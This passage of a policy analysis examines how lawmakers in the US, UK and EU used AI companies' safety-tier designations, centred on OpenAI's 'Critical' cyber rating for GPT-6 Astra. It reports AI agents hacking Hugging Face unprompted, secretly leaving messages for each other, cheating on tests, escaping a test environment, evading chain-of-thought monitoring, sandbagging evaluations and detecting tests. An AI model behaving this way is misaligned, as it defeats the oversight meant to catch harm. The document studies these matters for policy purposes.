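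OpenAI's highest tier, Critical, delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. Anyone who cites the tier as a reason for alarm should also mention the safeguards, though being reassured by them means relying on OpenAI's own judgement that they were good enough.

California's legislature cut from SB 53 a requirement to report to the Attorney General. That requirement would have covered Astra from 1 September, but probably not from 7 August, when OpenAI was still unsure.

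### Did an earlier model reach Critical?

On 29 July, before OpenAI had said anything about Astra, Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside AI safety experts believed the Hugging Face breach "may have crossed" the Critical threshold. Nolan described the threshold as a level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that any model had met it.

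The breach fits the second condition better than the first. One intrusion can't show that a model could attack many hardened systems. But nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the "high level desired goal" that the second condition allows. It is doubtful that the attack was "novel", since using stolen credentials is an old technique, and OpenAI's definition leaves it to judgement whether Hugging Face counts as "hardened".

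OpenAI said that one of the two models was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release and had since deactivated. On 7 August it listed the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it had not given the prototype that rating, but neither announcement explained why.

A law that took effect only when a company announced that a model was Critical would have come too late, whether the experts or OpenAI were right. The experts' view implies that OpenAI was slow to apply its own Critical tier, while OpenAI's view implies that a model in the lower tier had taken part in the breach that alarmed Washington.

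### Greg Brockman and the "AGI era"

Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI. Legislators had mostly avoided such claims. Asked at a press briefing for Astra's release whether the model could mark AGI's arrival, Brockman replied, "I think it might be about this model", but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

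Brockman was less definite elsewhere in the briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing a report in The New Stack, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He now thought of it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

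A tier designation and an AGI claim came from the same company in the same week, but Brockman did not derive one from the other in either account. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not mention AGI, and neither does the *Safety overview* (2026) it published with the model. Astra was designated Critical only in cybersecurity, which is one skill. The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, which has much more to do with AGI.

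The designation also hurt OpenAI more than Brockman's remark did. It brought delays, extra monitoring and restrictions on customers. Calling the model AGI no longer had any contractual consequence, and it was good publicity. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. The argument that admissions against a company's interest deserve extra weight therefore applies to the designation but hardly at all to Brockman's remark.

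The results OpenAI gave at the launch support a more modest description. Fried reported that Astra set records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. In a video demonstration, it built a 3D game and formatted a legal contract while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Those skills are wide-ranging, but OpenAI chose the demonstration, and none of the results establishes that Astra could do almost everything a person can. Fried thought it remained to be seen how well the model would handle advanced real-world work without making critical errors.

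Even someone who doubted Brockman could have used his remark to argue for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, pointed out that the American review Brockman cited was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. A legislator might have asked why a company that thought it had built AGI could decide for itself when to sell it. Neither the state sponsors' statement that day nor the letter Senator Richard Blumenthal sent six days later mentions the remark.

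### The state sponsors' press release and joint statement

On 3 September the legislators behind three state laws on advanced AI asked the leading developers to slow down together. They were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, which had that year passed the first state law to require outside safety audits. The five signed a joint statement that does not name a safety tier, though the press release from Wiener's office announcing it does.

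Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that the call for a pact followed new reports about OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). It added that the call "also comes as" OpenAI was unveiling Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. This is accurate, and OpenAI's designation of Astra had no hedge that the release could have omitted. The New York sponsors had not named a tier in any of their four 2025 releases. But "also comes as" only links the designation and the call in time, and the release does not explain what the designation proves.

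In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) relied on recent reports of agents planning to cheat on tests, hacking companies, and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this behaviour a "warning shot" and said essential systems would be at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue. The statement doesn't mention Astra, Critical or AGI.

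They also claimed that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act. OpenAI's designations would have quantified this claim. The company first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical on 1 September, less than seven months later. New York had taken sixteen months to turn the first draft of the RAISE Act into law.

The sponsors may have finished the statement before Astra's release, though OpenAI had announced four weeks earlier that a Critical designation was possible. A better explanation for leaving out the designation is that the sponsors were worried about control. One OpenAI test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard task. Without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. By that measure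 Astra, the Critical model, was less likely to go rogue than Sol, which was rated High, so the designation would have been awkward evidence for an argument about rogue agents.

A threshold could have been more useful in the remedy the five proposed. They wanted developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify, and to work together until safety progress had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems, but they did not propose a way to measure this. Developers could agree, for instance, not to train a model past a certain level of hacking ability until outsiders had tested the safeguards. They would first need a common threshold, since each company currently sets its own.

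### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main House response to the summer's events, the AI Kill Switch Act, predates the Astra news. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Anthropic's Jack Clark in 2025 about AI that does its own research, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or, as a last resort, a shutdown. Companies would have to report incidents and preserve records of them. The Washington Examiner, in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, put the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation.

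In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach and the government's use of an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. They did not cite a safety tier. One supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, said there that the most advanced systems would "soon provide meaningful assistance" with chemical and biological weapons. This is close to the ability that OpenAI's High tier covers, and "soon" was fair because OpenAI had first applied that tier as a precaution. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI went furthest, raising the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, but he presented it as a problem that the bill would not solve.

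On 10 August Lieu's office reposted a news article, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which described the possible Critical designation and then the bill. Lieu's words in the article come from a television interview on 6 August, the day before OpenAI's announcement, and concern models that were "already doing" unauthorised hacks. He was therefore not responding to the announcement, though a reader of the article might take the possible designation as a reason for the bill.

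Four days later, in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu again relied on incidents and did not mention Astra. He argued that a model had escaped its test environment without malice, simply to finish its task, and asked what would happen when someone gave a model bad intent. OpenAI had just published a partial answer, saying it could not rule out that Astra would be able to attack hardened targets if someone gave it only a goal.

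In the same article, Lieu complained that Washington had "no defined risk thresholds" and no options between inaction and a total shutdown. He was right about the government, but OpenAI had applied its own defined threshold a week earlier. Lieu's bill would let the government act against a model that posed a catastrophic risk, which requires some test for what counts as catastrophic. Congress could adapt OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, though it would also have to cover models like GPT-5.6 Sol that do harm without meeting them.

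### Blumenthal's letter and Astra's hidden reasoning

When OpenAI released Astra, the Senate was in recess until 14 September (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026), so senators responded by letter. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

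Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman the same day. In the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he asked about other incidents, websites where OpenAI's agents had secretly left messages for each other, and limits on what outside investigators could see. Two of his seven questions were about Astra, but he did not mention that OpenAI had just placed the model in its highest tier for cybersecurity.

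Blumenthal was concerned about whether people could still monitor the model. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI had admitted that this monitoring worked less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information.

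Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released a model it acknowledged was "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". OpenAI's safety overview mainly shows that Astra was *able* to evade monitoring, since the findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Blumenthal described an ability as a tendency, much as speakers in 2025 had reported "cannot rule out" as "can".

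His worry is still serious, and it applies to the tiers themselves. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities without being detected. If a future model did this without being told to, its developer might place it in too low a tier, and legislators who had learned to wait for a designation would then get no warning.

Blumenthal concluded that outside audits should be mandatory, as they would be under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Citing the Critical designation would have strengthened his case, because OpenAI alone had decided that its safeguards were sufficient for a model at that level.

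| Date (2026) | Document | Names Astra | Names Critical | Main evidence | What the writers inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July | Kill Switch Act press release | No | No | Hugging Face breach; federal action against Anthropic's models | Present danger |
| 14 August | Lieu's article | No | No | The breach and other companies' incidents | Present danger, and harder control later |
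| 3 September | Wiener's press release | Yes | Yes | Reports about OpenAI's agents | Present danger |
| 3 September | State sponsors' joint statement | No | No | Agents that cheated, hacked and deceived | Danger; also speed |
| 9 September | Blumenthal's letter | Yes | No | The agents' conduct; Astra's lower monitorability | Present danger, and a need for mandatory audits |

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

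Three weeks later, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Altman declined an invitation to testify. The main example at the hearing was the Hugging Face breach. Two detailed news accounts, Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), do not report anyone citing the Critical designation.

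Hawley wanted to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. This liability applies once a system has caused damage, whatever its tier. A designation could still matter in court, because a company that has publicly called a model Critical would have trouble arguing that it didn't know what the model could do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal hacking laws might be hard to apply to AI agents because they usually require proof of human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

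Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, gave evidence that complicates any argument based on the Critical threshold. He described an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money even to monitor their networks properly. OpenAI's threshold is about well-defended targets, but attackers can get into badly defended ones without a Critical model, so small water companies already faced much of the danger before Astra.

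Two witnesses argued that AI was advancing too fast, and they had better evidence than two designations. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he cited a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Clark appears to have described the same task to the House China committee, giving the threefold speedup as a 200 percent gain. Repeating one task avoids the problem of thresholds changing between models, and this task measures part of AI research. Hobbhahn also wrote that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

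Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, came nearest to an AGI claim. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence, by which he meant AI better than the best humans at everything, and planned to get there by automating their own research. He guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of automating it by the end of 2028. He based his argument on how the companies already worked and what the agents had done in July. He cited neither a tier nor Brockman's remark, although Astra's designation would have been an obvious example when he told the senators that AI was "rapidly becoming superhuman at hacking".

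Kokotajlo also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests will soon give almost no indication of how they behave elsewhere. He recommended much more openness about incidents, and cutting the share of computing power that the two companies use for AI research and development from around half to perhaps 10 percent.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and the argument about China

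By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had itself called on Congress, in early September, to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the rules as "capability-based" and lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) links the call to the wider alarm over models, including OpenAI's own, that had got into outside systems during tests.

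A capability-based rule would work more like a safety tier than Anthropic's June proposal, which applied to developers above certain levels of computing power and money. If such a rule had been in force in August, someone outside OpenAI would have assessed Astra before customers got it. The rule's value to Congress would depend on who set the thresholds, because companies that set their own would keep much of the control they have now.

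OpenAI later supported a measure that would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The White House, by contrast, announced the day before the hearing that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that the country could not rely only on voluntary commitments, which might prove to be "empty declarations".

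Other senators at the hearing warned that slowing down would help China, though they were discussing safeguards in general rather than responding to OpenAI. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said the country had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", since limits on American companies could put them at a disadvantage if China imposed none.

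Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would leave AI unrestricted. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents loose in an economy it controls so tightly. That is a good question about agents, but it doesn't fully answer Peters, because China could tightly control how people use AI and still develop more capable models as fast as possible.

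Ernst's remark gives too little weight to the length of the delay. Astra went from a possible Critical designation to release in 27 days. In June, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum had told a House subcommittee that leading foreign models were about four to six months behind American ones. A country with that lead can spend several weeks testing an unusually dangerous model and still be ahead. Ernst's objection is stronger against the state sponsors' pacing agreement, which had no end date, and against Kokotajlo's cut in research computing.

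OpenAI responded to the international problem on 21 September with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asked for complementary national and international rules, with shared measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. With shared measurements, a legislator in one country could compare models from several companies without working out how Critical differs from ASL-3. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals.

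## International reports and the British debate

When Yoshua Bengio's international panel of experts described lawmakers' evidence dilemma in January 2025, no developer had yet made a safety tier designation. A year later, the panel could cite several. British politicians could cite them too, but they argued mostly from incidents, conversations with company heads, and tests by the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI).

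### The International AI Safety Report

On 15 October 2025 the panel published an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covering new capabilities and their implications for risk. According to the announcement on PR Newswire (2025), the panel had begun issuing short updates because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the experts wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had been a recent development in January but by October were "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily.

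This is a claim about speed, and the panel was well placed to make it because its own report had fallen behind. But popularity is a loose measure of progress and gives a legislator little information about danger. A second update, which Bengio introduced in November, dealt with safeguards. Developers were increasingly layering them so that one failure would do less harm, as Anthropic had done with its ASL-3 protections.

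The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, used the precautionary designations directly. The blog barnoldlaw (2026) reprinted the executive summary, in which the panel wrote that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after they "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" in developing weapons. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, states in almost the same words that testing before release "could not rule out the possibility that systems could meaningfully help novices".

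The hedge was kept both times, whereas most of the American speakers dropped such qualifications. The panel placed the sentence under biological and chemical risks, so it supports a claim about danger, not about AGI. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, the panel also found substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise the real risk, because such weapons are hard to produce in practice.

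Neither sentence names a company or a tier, so a reader can't tell that Anthropic had applied a full tier while Google had reached only an alert threshold. The evidence is also slightly circular, because Anthropic had cited the panel's January 2025 report when it explained ASL-3, and the panel was now citing decisions like Anthropic's.

Some of the panel's findings on biology concern systems that no company designation covers. Bengio and colleagues rated 23 percent of the highest-performing specialised biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools they surveyed had any safeguards. Jassi Pannu had given Congress a similar warning in December. These numbers are probably a better argument for urgent action on biology than another High rating for a chatbot.

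Bengio and colleagues thought that AI progress up to 2030 might slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They made no specific policy recommendations. Anyone who cites the 2026 edition as an expert finding that AGI is near is relying on one of these possibilities and ignoring the others.

### Risk tiers in the European Union's Code of Practice

By then, the European Union had made tiers part of its regulatory system. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model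 has not reached.

The last condition prevents a developer from reaching the top of its scale with no higher tier defined. Anthropic no longer sets out an ASL-4 for future models, but its unnumbered thresholds could presumably serve the same purpose, since the Code does not prescribe names or numbers.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and give their reasons. They may answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution. Such a forecast would support a claim about how fast AI is advancing better than a single designation. However, the full documents go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only summaries, so the forecasts are of little use to a member of parliament who wants to quote them.

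European officials also had less need than American legislators to cite a tier as a reason for a new law, because they had passed theirs in 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. When a developer reaches a tier, the AI Office's concern is whether the developer is doing what it promised.

The German blog ai-monitor argued in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) that European rules apply too late, because they take effect when a model reaches the market, while laboratories use their best models internally for months to build the next ones. This objection is too broad, since the Code does ask for some risk assessment during development. It is stronger for a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

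### What British parliamentarians cited

Chi Onwurah chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees science and technology. On 4 September 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, she wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she based her argument on the Hugging Face breach and did not mention Astra or any tier.

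Onwurah asked what the breach implied for Britain's safety rules, whether companies had to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' pre-release tests. She also asked whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident", or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

The breach was better evidence for most of these questions because it had actually happened and didn't require anyone to interpret a threshold. The Astra designation would have helped with the question about testing, since Onwurah could have asked whether any British official had checked OpenAI's judgement that the model was safe enough to sell.

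The letter also concerned a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah did not connect this to Anthropic's safety warnings, but a committee worried about a company's influence on government has some reason to prefer evidence from other sources.

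Later that month Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised AI risk at Prime Minister's Questions in response to a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Davey he was "absolutely right that AI poses risks to our national security", but added that AI might also help to keep people safer. Burnham invited members of all parties to join the government's discussions.

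Hubinger's number is a personal estimate not based on any threshold or test, so a minister can acknowledge it without having to say what would change his mind.

The advocacy group ControlAI was meanwhile campaigning among London politicians about superintelligence. One supporter told Fortune (2026) that success would include formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat. A former defence secretary wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he had once considered nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity and now wanted to ban superintelligence. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urged Britain to prepare for the possibility that even the developers of the most advanced AI systems cannot reliably control them.

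A company's safety tier could help this campaign only to a limited extent, because the case for a ban depends largely on whether anyone could control such systems.

### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the world might be nearing a point where "the development of AI could involve little or no human at all". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. Such systems might not meet every definition of AGI, but people who expect recursive self-improvement usually expect AGI to follow soon, if it has not already arrived.

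The statement does not mention a safety tier. Burnham based it on recent conversations with AISI and with company heads, and on a letter from AISI that he had asked it to publish. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He had not yet spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, drew on company figures, their own tests and the July breach. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reported two of the figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares. Anthropic estimated that AI had led 26 percent of its research and development in August, a number that Marius Hobbhahn had also cited when he testified to the US Senate. ai-monitor listed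 others from the letter:

- Each OpenAI researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.
- About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged some 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50.

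These figures describe what AI is already doing inside the companies, so they bear on Burnham's claim much more directly than a rating for biology or hacking does. But most of them come from the companies, and appearing in a government letter does not make them independent. They also measure different things. Six days of agents' work may include a lot that no researcher would have bothered to do, and leading a quarter of the research is still some way from doing all of it.

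One designation was relevant to the tipping point. Thirteen days before Burnham spoke, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol was below that level. This was OpenAI's first High rating in the category, and ai-monitor mentioned the rating in its account of the AISI letter.

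In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined High self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reserved Critical for fully automated AI research, which is close to what Burnham described. The rating partly supports him, because a model had entered the tier below the one he feared, but it also implies that OpenAI did not think Astra had reached the tipping point. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but its only tier-specific section on self-improvement covers tests for High.

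Burnham's wording was less cautious than that of the AI Security Institute (AISI). De Zoete and Burnikell believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but Faisal quotes them as "highly uncertain" about this. AISI's background paper of the same day, *Technical primer*, gives equal room to the possibility that progress slows. Burnham told MPs that it "looks like we could be approaching" the point where capabilities outrun control, which keeps most of the doubt. In the quotation his office prepared for the press, the world simply "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted him as saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months".

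The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack, and Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, though investigators were still working on the case. He cited the attack to argue for better defences at home, including a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, to address the tipping point. Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, and it would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

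This division makes sense because Parliament can require a water company to report an attack whether or not AI is about to design its own successors, but Britain alone cannot control AI research in San Francisco.

| Date (2026) | Speaker or document | Main evidence | What the speaker inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February | International AI Safety Report | Precautionary designations, without tier names | Possible danger, with real-world risk uncertain |
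| 4 September | Onwurah's letter | Hugging Face breach | That voluntary commitments might be insufficient |
| September | Burnham's reply to Davey | An Anthropic researcher's warning | A risk to national security, with possible benefits |
| 29 November | AISI's letter | Company figures, AISI's tests, the July breach | Speed, and weakening human control |
| 30 November | Burnham at the Liaison Committee | AISI's advice, talks with company heads | A possible tipping point close to an AGI claim |

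### What AISI's own measurements add

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers trends from the first two years. AISI published its test results on Astra the day after Burnham spoke, and they show how a public evaluator helps legislators.

For a test called Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a company network, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately planted no way in. A model had to find a route and exploit it on its own. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes runs of both models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Both Astra models solved the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had expected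 the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

OpenAI's Critical threshold includes the ability to attack a well-defended target when given only a broad goal, and AISI, a government body, had watched models do something very similar. AISI sells no models, so there is no reason to suspect that its warning is marketing. It also gave three models the same task, so their results are easy to compare. The test's designers had underestimated how soon a model would pass it, which is also evidence that AI is advancing quickly.

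Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on that network were much below 80 percent. The result doesn't show how the model would do on other networks or, because AISI removed the safeguards, what an ordinary customer can do with it. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is reasonable, since defences take time to improve and other developers may release similar models with weaker safeguards.

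AISI also measured whether AI could help supervise AI. When it used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for misconduct by another model, Astra missed 19 percent of the known violations. It missed 51 percent when it could also read the other model's chain of thought, perhaps because the other model's explanations were persuasive. A company could score well on every capability tier and still have this problem, because the tiers mostly grade what a model can do rather than how well anyone can supervise it.

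Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85 percent of runs, even though AISI had tried to disguise the tests. This weakens evidence of good behaviour much more than evidence of skill. A model that suspects a test might behave well or deliberately fail a task because of it, but it cannot complete a network attack without the skill to do so. Legislators can therefore put more trust in a public test that finds a dangerous ability than in one that finds none.

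AISI still depends on the companies for access. In spring 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes that AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos and later found a substantial gap between its abilities and those of the finished model. A minister who quoted the first result would therefore have understated the danger.

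Compulsory access would solve part of this, but it would change AISI's relationship with the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. It now relies on the companies' cooperation, and they may share less with a body whose findings can stop a release. Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

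AISI's results also have no agreed threshold for government action. Passing Zero Energy shows that a model can break into a well-designed network, but it has no consequences under British law, whereas OpenAI's Critical rating at least triggered the company's own safeguards. Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

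## Critics who said the tests prove less than claimed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the Astra models on its own network and saw a dangerous ability firsthand. Legislators who cite ASL-3 or a High rating in biology, by contrast, mostly have to rely on tests that the companies chose and interpreted. Since 2025, researchers and policy analysts have disputed how much those tests prove, and some of their objections weaken the claim about AGI more than the claim about danger.

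### One hazard or general ability

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a well-known alternative to the view that AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence. They argued that policymakers who see AI as a normal technology will choose very different protections from those who see it as humanlike. They thought drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They described normal AI as the median outcome but gave no probability.

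Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on models staying weak, so a new safety tier designation doesn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. They had also argued in a follow-up essay that AGI is not a milestone. If they are right, no tier can show that such a milestone is close.

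In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they separated their reasons for expecting slow effects on jobs from their reasons for thinking society can withstand misuse. On that division, a rating for biology or hacking is relevant only to misuse. But they also wanted governments to act quickly. They argued that policymakers could either invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, or have to resort later to harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which they called "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". A legislator who cited ASL-3 in support of investing in resilience would be arguing for speed without making any claim about AGI.

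The tests behind ASL-3 show that a model near a dangerous threshold can still have large gaps in ability, even within biology. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model matched or beat people on questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but did much worse than people at interpreting scientific figures. On four of six computational biology tasks, it scored clearly below the level at which Anthropic would have started to worry.

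The best reply to these critics is that a general-purpose model reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts Claude with AlphaFold, which is specialised for biology. Claude learned about virology, finance and fan fiction from the same body of text, and its knowledge of biology grew as the model improved overall.

AI models have improved in other areas too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of how well AI agents do research, reports that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for recent models. It also cites Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and lists GPT-6 Astra at 98 percent on a revised set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had put the same model in its Critical tier for cybersecurity.

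A biology or cybersecurity tier is therefore related to general progress, but the evidence for that progress comes from the mathematics results and the task lengths. A legislator who wants to argue that AGI is near could cite those results directly and leave out the tier. They would still have to address another study in the same review, which found untested claims in about half of the reasoning it examined and few cases where a model revised its conclusion when the evidence contradicted it.

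### What "cannot rule out" rested on

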